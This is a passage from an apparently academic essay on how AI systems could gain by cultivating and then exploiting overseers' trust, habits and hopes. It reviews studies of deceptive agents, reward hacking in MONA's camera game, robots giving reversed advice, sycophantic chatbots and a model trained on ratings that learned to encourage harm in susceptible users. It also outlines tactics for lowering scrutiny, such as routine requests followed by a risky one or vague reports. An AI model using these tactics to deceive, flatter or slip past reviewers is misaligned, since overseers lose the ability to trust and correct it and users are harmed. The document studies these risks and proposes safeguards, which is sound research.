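An overseer who has come to see an AI system as reliable may check its next piece of work less closely. A night's sleep may relieve an overseer's fatigue, but it doesn't change their opinion of the system. If training rewards the system over many interactions, the system can gain by building trust now and using it later. A diagram of a single interaction leaves out that later gain.

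### A small report and a large one

Suppose a system writes a small report and then a large one. Using invented numbers, approval is worth 1 to the system for the small report and 4 for the large one. A careful report always wins approval, but the extra work offsets 55% of that value. A careless report wins approval only if the overseer doesn't check it. The probability that the overseer skips the check equals their trust in the system, which starts at 0.5. Trust rises to 0.6 if they approve the small report and falls to 0.3 if they catch a flaw in it.

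An analyst who draws a separate diagram for each report treats trust as fixed. Trust affects approval, but it forms before the system writes the report, so no path runs from the decision through trust to reward. By the path test, then, the system has no incentive to influence trust in either diagram. The analyst also expects two careless reports, because at a trust of 0.5 a careless report earns 50% of its value and a careful one earns 45%.

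Joining the two diagrams shows a new path. It runs from the small report to whether the overseer finds a flaw, then to the overseer's trust, to whether they check the large report, and to that report's approval.

| Small report | Reward from small report | Expected reward from large report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.50 | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| Careful | 0.45 | 2.40 | 2.85 |

The system does best by writing a careful small report and then a careless large one, giving up 0.05 at first and gaining 0.30 later. After the careful small report, a flawed large one gets through 60% of the time. If trust instead took the value it would have had after a careless small report, the flawed large one would get through 45% of the time on average. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on trust.

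As with the flattering cover note, this incentive exists only if training adds up the reward from both occasions. But the small report contains no flattery or false statements, so a safeguard that screens for manipulative messages would not flag it.

### Reputation as an investment

Economists studied how trust becomes leverage long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. Only actions can show reliability, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful work. The theory explains how lasting relationships can work without binding contracts, and when someone benefits from exploiting the trust they have built.

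Sobel built on earlier work about reputation in games. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that players often seem to seek a reputation early in a game, although some formal models with a fixed number of rounds didn't predict this. They revised one such model by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, argued that a firm may rationally fight its first competitors at a loss, because its reputation will deter later ones. An analyst who looked only at the first fight would miss this later benefit and call the fight a mistake.

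Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives a formula for what a reputation is worth. The world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is correct with probability γ. A good adviser reports the signal, while a biased one always says 1. If the decision-maker thinks the adviser is good with probability λ, then in the last round

$$P(\text{state } 1 \mid \text{adviser says } 1) = \frac{1 - \lambda + \lambda\gamma}{2 - \lambda}$$

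Suppose the signal is correct 90% of the time. Hearing "1" raises the decision-maker's belief in state 1 from 50% to 63% when λ is 0.5, and from 50% to 83% when λ is 0.9. The same false statement therefore moves the decision-maker more than twice as far when the adviser has a better reputation.

Concern for reputation makes the biased adviser more honest in the first round but not in the last. It can also make a good adviser less honest. Because biased advisers say 1 more often, saying 0 improves an adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be wrong. A good adviser who wants people to listen later may therefore say 0 even when the evidence points to 1. Morris shows that if this concern is strong enough, the first round of advice carries no information. By the same logic, an AI system that shared its user's goals could still distort its reports to protect the user's trust.

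*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies reputation theory to AI agents. A user can do a task personally or, at lower cost, pay an agent a fee to attempt it. The agent first reports high or low confidence, and it collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user sees how well the agent performs only after delegating.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of this game, meaning an outcome in which neither side gains by changing strategy. If the user believed the agent always reported honestly, they would blame bad luck when it failed after reporting high confidence, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation. An agent may also sometimes gain by claiming low confidence, because a user who doesn't delegate never sees it fail.

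Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true probability of success. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the user understood the agent's strategy, because the reports no longer carry the information the user needs. The user was part of the mathematical model, so the experiment is evidence about the agent's behaviour but not about how people would respond.

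### How quickly trust grows

An analyst who wants to measure this leverage needs a rule for how trust changes. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 using two counts, α and β. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds another weight to β. Expected trust is

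$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Suppose that the counts α and β both start at 2, so trust is 0.5, and that each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β. Ten successes raise α to 12 and trust to 12/14, or 0.86. One failure then raises β to 5 and lowers trust to 12/17, or 0.71. The system would need 18 more successes to get back to 0.86. From the same starting point, one success gives 0.60 and one failure gives 0.29, which are close to the values in the example of the two reports.

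The model reflects two patterns that researchers have observed in people's trust. Failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust becomes more stable with experience. Because of the second pattern, a betrayal reduces trust less when it follows a long record of success. In the model, a failure after ten successes lowers trust by 15 percentage points, but one after a hundred successes lowers it by only 3.

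In this simple form, the model also gives every success the same weight, however easy the task. If people weigh successes this way, a system can build trust on easy tasks and use that trust on hard ones, where its record is weak evidence of how well it will do.

### Robots that plan around trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that used its easy tasks in this way. The robot and a person cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves. The accompanying table shows the team's reward for each outcome.

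| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

First, 222 online participants rated their trust in the robot after each move. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Participants who trusted the robot more were less likely to step in, especially when it reached for the glass. A model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it.

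The robot then planned its moves using an estimate of the person's trust, which it treated as a latent state. It moved the bottles first, when people had little reason to step in, and the glass last. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass because it offered the highest reward.

The trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward in both an online study of 201 people and a laboratory study of 20 people who worked beside a real robot. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

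Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots, so the advantage probably came from leaving the risky object until trust had grown. A robot that always started with the easiest object might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one. The robot never failed in either experiment, so the trust it built was deserved.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it were 90% likely to drop the glass and could fail on purpose with any object. In the best plan, the robot starts with the can as a test. If the person doesn't step in, the robot infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will take over when it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. No participant interacted with a robot that failed on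 purpose.

Guo and colleagues show how much such a plan depends on the robot's assumptions about people. In their simulation, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. The gear prevents serious injury but takes time to put on, and the robot's reward penalises both injuries and delays.

One study compared two models of a person who distrusts a robot. In the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot's advice and uses their own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

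The robot gave honest advice under the disuse model. Under the reverse psychology model, it told people who distrusted it the opposite of what it thought they should do. It also gave bad advice to some people with trust near the middle of the scale, to make them more distrustful. Someone who reliably does the opposite of what they are told is as easy to steer as someone who reliably obeys. Distrust was also quicker to create than trust, because a failure changed trust twice as much as a success.

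The path test flags trust under both models, because they differ only in the function that determines what a distrustful person does.

Using the wrong function also lowers the robot's score. When people started with low trust and the robot had accurate sensors, a robot that modeled people as doing the opposite of its advice, when they actually ignored it, scored −809 on average. A robot that correctly modeled them as ignoring its advice scored −711.

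Guo and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation by adding a bonus for actions that increased trust. The bonus made honest advice the best choice in most situations, but the robot still gave reversed advice at the last site. The bonus barely lowered the average score when people started with high trust, but lowered it from −768 to −833 when they started with low trust and practised reverse psychology. The simulation involved no human participants, and the paper's evidence for reverse psychology comes from research on how people treat one another, so the study doesn't show that people respond to robots this way.

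### When approval becomes a habit

Trust is a judgement about the system, so new evidence can change it. A habit forms through repetition, until a familiar cue triggers the response without the person weighing the decision again. A reviewer might approve a request because it looks like the last hundred, even if they don't fully trust the system that sent it. In habituation, a related process, people respond less to something they see repeatedly, such as a request to check code.

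In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern among people who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 reviewers over seven months in 2025, with at least ten reviews from each. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half.

Reviewers also wrote less. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and the number of words in those comments fell by 28%, from 18.6 to 13.5 per review. The typical size of the submissions stayed about the same. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

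Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust:** reviewers learned that the agents' code was usually good and relaxed accordingly.
- **Workload:** a growing backlog pushed reviewers towards approval. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.
- **Habituation:** reviewers inspected less after many uneventful approvals.

The study favours habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many comments explain what is wrong with the code. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will write less and approve more, even if they read every line. Someone with good reason to trust an agent might also sensibly spend less time checking its work. The study didn't measure code quality, and the agents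 received updates during the period, so it can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

The reason reviewers scrutinize a system less over time matters for incentive analysis because it determines what the system must do to reduce scrutiny. If reviewers are learning from experience, the system has to keep doing good work to keep their trust. If they are overloaded, it could send more requests. If they have formed a habit, it could send many routine requests and then present a risky one in the same format. In a diagram that covers several reviews, the analyst can represent habit with a node at each step. Past approvals strengthen the habit, which makes the next approval more likely.

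### Simulated supervisors and customers

Recent experiments have examined deception over longer interactions, but they used language models in place of people. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks. A simulated supervisor gave feedback and kept a trust score, while random events such as missing data put pressure on the model. A separate language model then checked the whole history for deception.

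One simulation found deception in 21% of interactions for the most honest model, Claude Sonnet 4, and in 79% for the least honest, a version of DeepSeek V3 from March 2025. Newer models have since replaced both. The more deceptive models ended up less trusted, so deception generally didn't benefit them in this simulation. Some of the deception was hard to detect from individual steps, and an auditor with the whole history found 7.1% more than one that saw only the step after each event.

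*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny customers something they were owed. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew what the customer was owed. In one set of conversations they told the model to lie, and in another, which produced the results below, they gave it only the business reason. Each simulated customer started with low, medium or high trust, and those with more trust checked the agent's claims less often.

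Of the 18 models, 11 lied in at least 20% of cases to customers who started with low trust. The table shows the average results for those 11 models.

| Customer's starting trust | Agent lies | Lie succeeds | Customer detects lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 38% | 18% | 72% |
| High | about 38% | 58% | 32% |

The agents didn't lie more often to trusting customers, so the experiment provides no evidence that they were exploiting trust strategically. But lies to those customers worked three times as often, and a system trained on the results of many such conversations could learn to take advantage of that. The size of this effect is weak evidence about real customers, because the researchers had programmed the simulated ones to check less when they trusted more.

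### Shortening the system's horizon

If leverage comes from later rewards, designers can stop counting those rewards in training. *MONA* replaces them with the overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be, so the system has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

In the example of the two reports, MONA would remove approval of the large report from the training target for the small one. Training would no longer reward the small report for the later effects of the trust it builds, so the system would have no reason to write a careful small report just to get a flawed large one approved.

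An experiment in a simple game supports the idea that a shorter planning horizon helps. An agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and pushing both in. In *MONA*, cheating became more common as the agent's planning horizon got longer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports from the released data that an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

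Those results relied on a perfect source of approval. When *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced it with a learned model, the best version still never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The runs were short pilots, so longer training might improve the result. The game contains no person whose trust could grow, so it doesn't directly test whether MONA prevents a system from cultivating trust.

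A short horizon also removes a reason to behave well. In the example, a system that ignored the large report would submit a careless small one, because it would no longer have an incentive to keep the overseer's trust. Arghal and colleagues find that once an agent is short-sighted enough, its only best response is to exaggerate its confidence. MONA relies on the overseer's approval to discourage careless work, which works only if the overseer notices the carelessness. If trust or habit has made the overseer check less, the system can still gain by exploiting that.

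As with path-specific objectives, trust and habit can keep growing as side effects. An overseer could even restore the incentive to build trust by approving steps because they seem likely to make users more trusting. If designers treat a whole conversation as one step, the system can gain trust at the beginning and exploit it at the end. *MONA* advises making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

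The method also lowers performance, because a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good in advance. For this reason, *MONA* didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Earned and exploited trust

People need to trust reliable systems, since a person who checks everything saves little time by delegating. Trust is earned if it comes from an honest record and matches how reliable the system is at the specific task. A system exploits trust when it uses it to get approval for work the person would reject if they checked it.

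In the example of the two reports, the small report was as good as it looked, so the overseer had some reason to trust the system more. The system then exploited that trust with the large report. The robot that planned to drop bottles on purpose is the opposite case. It would have made the person's trust in its handling of the glass more accurate, but by misleading them about its handling of bottles.

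The path test can't distinguish these cases because they all run through the same trust node. Designers can weaken the link between trust and checking. If the overseer checked a random 60% of reports regardless of the system's record, a careless report would earn 40% of its value and a careful one 45%. The system would do best by writing both reports carefully, and it wouldn't benefit from extra trust.

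Yu and colleagues suggest related measures for code review, such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but haven't tested them. Random checks also take up attention that trust would have saved. An overseer whose trust had reached 0.86 would otherwise check only 14% of reports, so checking 60% would require more than four times as much work.

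## Does it matter what the overseer wants to be true?

An overseer's verdict often affects the overseer, but the diagrams so far show only someone who reads a piece of work, forms a judgement and reports it. A manager may have promised customers a launch date, or an engineer may have spent a year on the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use AI agents must pursue their own goals and oversee the agent at the same time, so they have a reason to approve its work.

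### Distorted reports and distorted beliefs

An overseer who privately thinks a system is unsafe may approve it anyway to earn a bonus. This is self-interest, which distorts the report but not the belief. In motivated reasoning, the overseer instead weighs the evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, and sincerely comes to believe the system is safe. Economists often cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1987 and 1990 papers on motivated reasoning. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2020) studies a common form, wishful thinking, in which people think an outcome is more likely because they hope for it.

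The threat of an audit may deter an overseer who is lying, but it will do less to deter one who sincerely believes the system is safe, because they expect the audit to prove them right.

An organisation can't tell from approval records whether its overseer is a wishful thinker or has different preferences. Caplin and Leahy (2019) show in *Wishful Thinking* that, in their model, a person with distorted beliefs makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different preferences. They suggest collecting data on beliefs as well as choices.

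They also cite evidence that stakes do change beliefs. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec paid people to make accurate predictions, both before and after giving them a stake in the outcome. People tended to reverse a prediction when they stood to gain more from the outcome they had considered less likely. In a survey of Japanese firms, exporters tended to expect the yen to weaken and importers expected it to strengthen, in line with their interests.

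### The price of optimism

In Caplin and Leahy's model, people enjoy expecting a good outcome but pay a psychological cost for believing something far from what the evidence supports. They choose the beliefs that maximise

$$\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;-\; c\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)\ln\frac{\gamma(\omega)}{\bar\gamma(\omega)}$$

Here ω is a possible outcome and u(ω) is its payoff. The probability an objective observer would give it is γ̄(ω), γ(ω) is the probability the person chooses to believe, and c sets the cost of distortion. The solution is

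$$\gamma(\omega) = \frac{\bar\gamma(\omega)\,e^{u(\omega)/c}}{\sum_{\omega'}\bar\gamma(\omega')\,e^{u(\omega')/c}}$$

Suppose the evidence gives a system a 0.6 chance of being safe. Whatever the verdict, a safe system is worth 1 to the overseer and a dangerous one is worth 0, and c is 1. The overseer then puts the chance of safety at 0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4), or about 0.80.

The stake multiplies the overseer's odds that the system is safe by e, or about 2.7, so they approve it on weaker evidence. Suppose the overseer starts out 50% confident that the system is safe and approves it only if they reach at least 80%. Without a stake, they would need evidence that is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. The stake lowers that requirement to about 1.5 times.

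In this model, wishful thinking can't make an outcome seem possible when the evidence rules it out, or make a near-certain one seem much more likely. The largest distortion in this example raises the overseer's estimate of the chance of safety from 38% to 62%, so the overseer expects success where an objective observer would expect failure.

Caplin and Leahy expect wishful thinking to be strongest when people have little experience or when several theories fit the evidence. This suggests a system could gain by being vague. If an ambiguous report lowered c from 1 to 0.5, the same 0.6 chance would seem like 0.92.

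Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, apply a similar model to financial analysts. The same analysts underreact when they forecast a firm's earnings and overreact when they forecast its capital spending. The model can produce both patterns when only the penalty for distorting beliefs changes. This is only indirect evidence of wishful thinking among professionals, because a model can fit forecasts without showing what the forecasters hoped for.

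### When persuasion gets harder

An overseer's payoff usually depends on their own verdict as well as on whether the system is safe. Augias and Barreto work out how this changes the evidence a persuader needs. In their model, a wishful overseer approves when the evidence puts the chance of safety at or above

$$\mu = \frac{e^{r_U/c} - e^{a_U/c}}{\left(e^{r_U/c} - e^{a_U/c}\right) + \left(e^{a_S/c} - e^{r_S/c}\right)}$$

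where a and r are the payoffs from approving and rejecting, and the subscripts S and U mean that the system is safe or unsafe. The table applies this formula to four invented sets of payoffs, with c equal to 1.

| Overseer's situation | Approve: safe / unsafe | Reject: safe / unsafe | Threshold with accurate beliefs | Threshold with wishful beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in success and failure | 1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 50% | 27% |
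| Faces a heavy penalty for unsafe approvals | 1 / −9 | 0 / 0 | 90% | 37% |
| Earns a reward for finding flaws | 0 / 0 | −1 / 1 | 50% | 73% |
| Earns the same for any correct verdict | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the payoff from rejecting is zero whether or not the system is safe, so an overseer who rejects has no reason to distort their beliefs. An overseer who approves at the 27% threshold comes to believe that the system is 73% likely to be safe.

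An overseer prone to wishful thinking is harder to persuade when the persuader wants the more cautious choice. Wishful thinking always favours an action that has both the highest possible payoff and the widest gap between its good and bad outcomes. If one action has the highest possible payoff and the other has the widest gap, wishful thinking favours the first when beliefs are easy to distort and the second when they are hard to distort.

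Augias and Barreto give the example of a health agency that promotes a preventive treatment. With their illustrative values, a person with accurate beliefs would accept treatment once the chance of a high infection risk reached 27%, while a wishful person would wait until it reached 69%. An AI monitor that honestly warned of a flaw could likewise need stronger evidence to persuade an overseer who hoped to launch on time.

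The second row shows that penalties have much less effect on a wishful overseer. Raising the penalty for an unsafe approval from 1 to 9 moves the accurate overseer's threshold from 50% to 90%, but the wishful overseer's only from 27% to 37%. Even an unlimited penalty wouldn't raise it past 37%, because a larger loss also gives the overseer more reason to believe it won't happen.

This prediction depends on the assumption that people don't weigh the harm of acting on a false belief when they choose what to believe. Some other economic models include that harm. Augias and Barreto cite an experiment by Coutts that favours a psychological cost of distorting beliefs, but much more evidence would be needed to show that real overseers respond so weakly to penalties.

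### Telling users what they want to hear

An AI system can exploit people's hopes without mentioning a bonus or a deadline. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their views, even when the users are wrong. Many users would like to hear that they behaved well in an argument. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI tells them so.

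In the first test, 11 language models responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had ruled against the writer of every selected post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or critical chatbot.

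People who received affirmation rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" than people who received criticism, depending on the experiment. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to make amends and rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the affirmed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

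These experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic, and one had no special instructions.

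In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But participants rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable.

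Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the accurate version's tone, rather than its disagreement, may explain its low ratings. They also measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones.

For incentive analysis, it matters whether a sycophantic system gains by changing people's beliefs or only by pleasing them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people that separate the two effects. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If enjoyment determines ratings, a system trained on ratings has an incentive to validate its users, and their overconfidence could be a side effect.

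The effects may also outlast a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies, one lasting three weeks, which found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

### Misled without wishing

None of these experiments shows that people's hopes distorted their beliefs. A sycophantic system also controls which evidence its users see, and that could mislead someone who doesn't care about the answer.

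In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had no stake in the answer and updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each user began undecided between two answers and talked to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot drew two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reported one. An impartial chatbot chose which piece to report at random, while a sycophantic one chose whichever best supported the user's stated opinion.

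A sycophantic chatbot can mislead these users without lying. When a user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can do so 64% of the time, because only one of its two pieces of evidence has to support the belief. Even when a chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies, users who assumed it was impartial became 99% certain of the false answer significantly more often than users of a chatbot that really was impartial.

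Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, though some were still misled. Because these users model the chatbot correctly, Ville's inequality implies that they reach 99% certainty in the false answer at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. That risk is small for one person, but Chandra and colleagues note that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

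Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on people. They first proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from the rule a user currently believes, each user becomes more certain, but the average belief across users doesn't move towards the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 while an AI showed them further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also increased people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. Participants had no obvious reason to hope for a particular rule, such as "increases by two", so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain these results.

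Selective agreement can therefore mislead people even when they aren't hoping for a particular answer. To separate this effect from wishful thinking, an experiment would need to hold the evidence fixed and change only people's stake in the outcome. If wishful thinking also plays a part, their beliefs should move towards the outcome that pays them; otherwise, their beliefs should stay the same. The prediction experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec comes close to this test, and its results support a separate effect of the stake.

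The two causes can also add to each other. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, one favourable fact moves an unsuspecting user from 50% to 60%. If that user also had the stake in the earlier example, the 60% would become 80%.

### Adding the stake to the diagram

In a diagram that includes these effects, arrows run from the system's report to the evidence the overseer sees, then to the overseer's belief that the system is safe, and then to approval. The overseer's stake is a separate node with two arrows, one to belief, representing motivated reasoning, and one directly to approval, representing self-interest.

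If an employer fixed the stake in advance, the system can't change it but can still exploit it, as with the overseer's tiredness. Suppose a thorough report provides evidence that is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, while a thin report's evidence is only 1.5 times as likely. Approval is worth 1 to the system, and the extra work of a thorough report subtracts 0.2. As before, the overseer starts out 50% confident that the system is safe and approves at 80%.

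| Overseer | Belief after thin report | Belief after thorough report | System's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 60% | 80% | Thorough |
| Stake of 1 | just over 80% | 92% | Thin |

The system therefore has a response incentive on the stake. An analyst who tested it only with reviewers who had no stake might conclude that it always writes thorough reports.

Sometimes the system can also change the stake. An agent that finishes most of a project before it asks for permission gives the user more to lose by refusing. An assistant could encourage a team to announce a launch date before the safety review. In these cases, the diagram needs an arrow from the system's decision to the stake, which completes a path to approval and creates a control incentive.

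A path-specific objective that treated the overseer's stake as delicate would remove the reward for raising that stake. The system could still write thin reports for overseers who already had a stake, because those reports would win approval without changing it.

### Reviewers with less to gain

An organisation can give the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies this principle to auditing by barring accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. The law is a precedent for separating the roles, but it doesn't prove that separation improves judgement, and companies still pay their own auditors.

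Experiments that remove the stake are more informative. Caplin and Leahy cite work by Exley and Kessler in which people treated meaningless signals about their own ability as good news. When the experimenters removed the motive to do so, people appeared unbiased. Augias and Barreto cite experimental evidence that people deceive themselves when they face medical tests. This supports the idea that a personal stake distorts judgement, but it doesn't test whether an independent doctor would judge better.

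Separating review from a stake in the result is hardest for people who use AI agents on their own work, because nobody else may be available to review it. Before they see a result, or before they learn how much depends on it, they could write down what would make them reject it. In a company, an independent reviewer may still share colleagues' hopes for a product. Bénabou's *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* treats groupthink as a social form of the same distortion.

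Pay also affects reviewers' verdicts. In the model, rewarding them only for finding flaws makes them reject systems that are probably safe. Paying them the same for every correct verdict keeps the approval threshold at 50% but doesn't make their beliefs accurate. A reviewer whose evidence supports a 60% chance that a system is safe will approve it and believe the chance is about 80%, so they may stop checking too soon.

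Even a reviewer with nothing to gain can be misled if the system chooses what they see. Participants in Batista and Griffiths's experiment did best with examples that didn't depend on their guesses, so reviewers should pick test cases at random instead of letting the system choose them.

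## Does a model of the typical person protect everyone?

An analyst who fits a diagram's functions to data from many people gets a model of an average person, which can hide a tactic that works on only a few of those people.

Suppose a chatbot's reward comes from its users' ratings. In this invented example, heavy flattery slightly irritates 98% of users and lowers the chatbot's reward by 0.01 with each of them, but raises it by 0.6 with each of the other 2%. If the chatbot flatters everyone, it gains an average of 0.0022 per user, which an analyst might well dismiss as negligible. If it flatters only the 2%, it gains an average of 0.012 across all users, more than five times as much.

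The average can even have the wrong sign. The last column of the table assumes that flattery raises the reward by 0.4 instead of 0.6 with susceptible users.

| Who gets flattered | Average gain per user (0.6) | Average gain per user (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0022 | −0.0018 |
| Users picked out by an imperfect cue | 0.0103 | 0.0067 |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |

In the last column, a model of the average user predicts that the chatbot will never flatter anyone, but a chatbot that can tell its users apart will flatter one in fifty of them.

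The chatbot doesn't have to tell susceptible users from the rest very well. With the imperfect cue in the table, it picks out 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the rest, so nearly three quarters of the people it picks out aren't susceptible. The chatbot still does better by using the cue, because it loses only 0.01 for each mistake.

Safeguards that limit average harm have the same weakness. If designers allow an average shift of 0.05 in users' preferences, a system could stay within the limit while shifting 2% of users by 2.5 each.

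### What the system can tell about a user

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive already allows for differences between people, because Everitt and colleagues state it separately for each situation the system can observe. One such situation is enough for a diagram to admit the incentive, so an incentive that exists only with 2% of users still counts.

But the analyst has to give the user's type its own node, with one arrow to the user's response and another to whatever the system observes, such as the wording of a message. If the analyst leaves the type in the noise, users' messages and responses will share a hidden cause, as the overseer's judgements did in the tiredness example.

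The path test flags the user's response with or without this node. The averaged model goes wrong at the next step, when the analyst adds numbers to judge whether the incentive is worth worrying about.

A second test measures how much the system would gain by learning a user's type. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would raise the best utility the system can attain. In the first version of the example, knowing each user's type raises the gain from 0.0022 to 0.012. That difference is a warning even if designers never intend to give the system this information, because Everitt and colleagues note that a system can get access to a variable through unanticipated correlations.

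### A chatbot that learned whom to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down", then trained Llama on both. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

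In one of the four settings, users asked for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. At first, every simulated user gave good ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish, and the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage such wishes. In one example, it praised a pharmacist with a gambling problem for a "clever" plan to sell medication taken from work.

Williams and colleagues then made most users rate the replies more sensibly. Each user had a short profile, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

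The profiles made the susceptible users easy to spot, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of each type:

- **Favourite colour:** the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original profiles.
- **Subtle messages:** without a profile, and with only faint clues in the user's message, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but had no trouble with two.
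- **Identical openings:** both types began with the same message, so only their later replies could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The chatbot therefore needed no concept of vulnerability. Any cue that predicted a user's ratings was enough.

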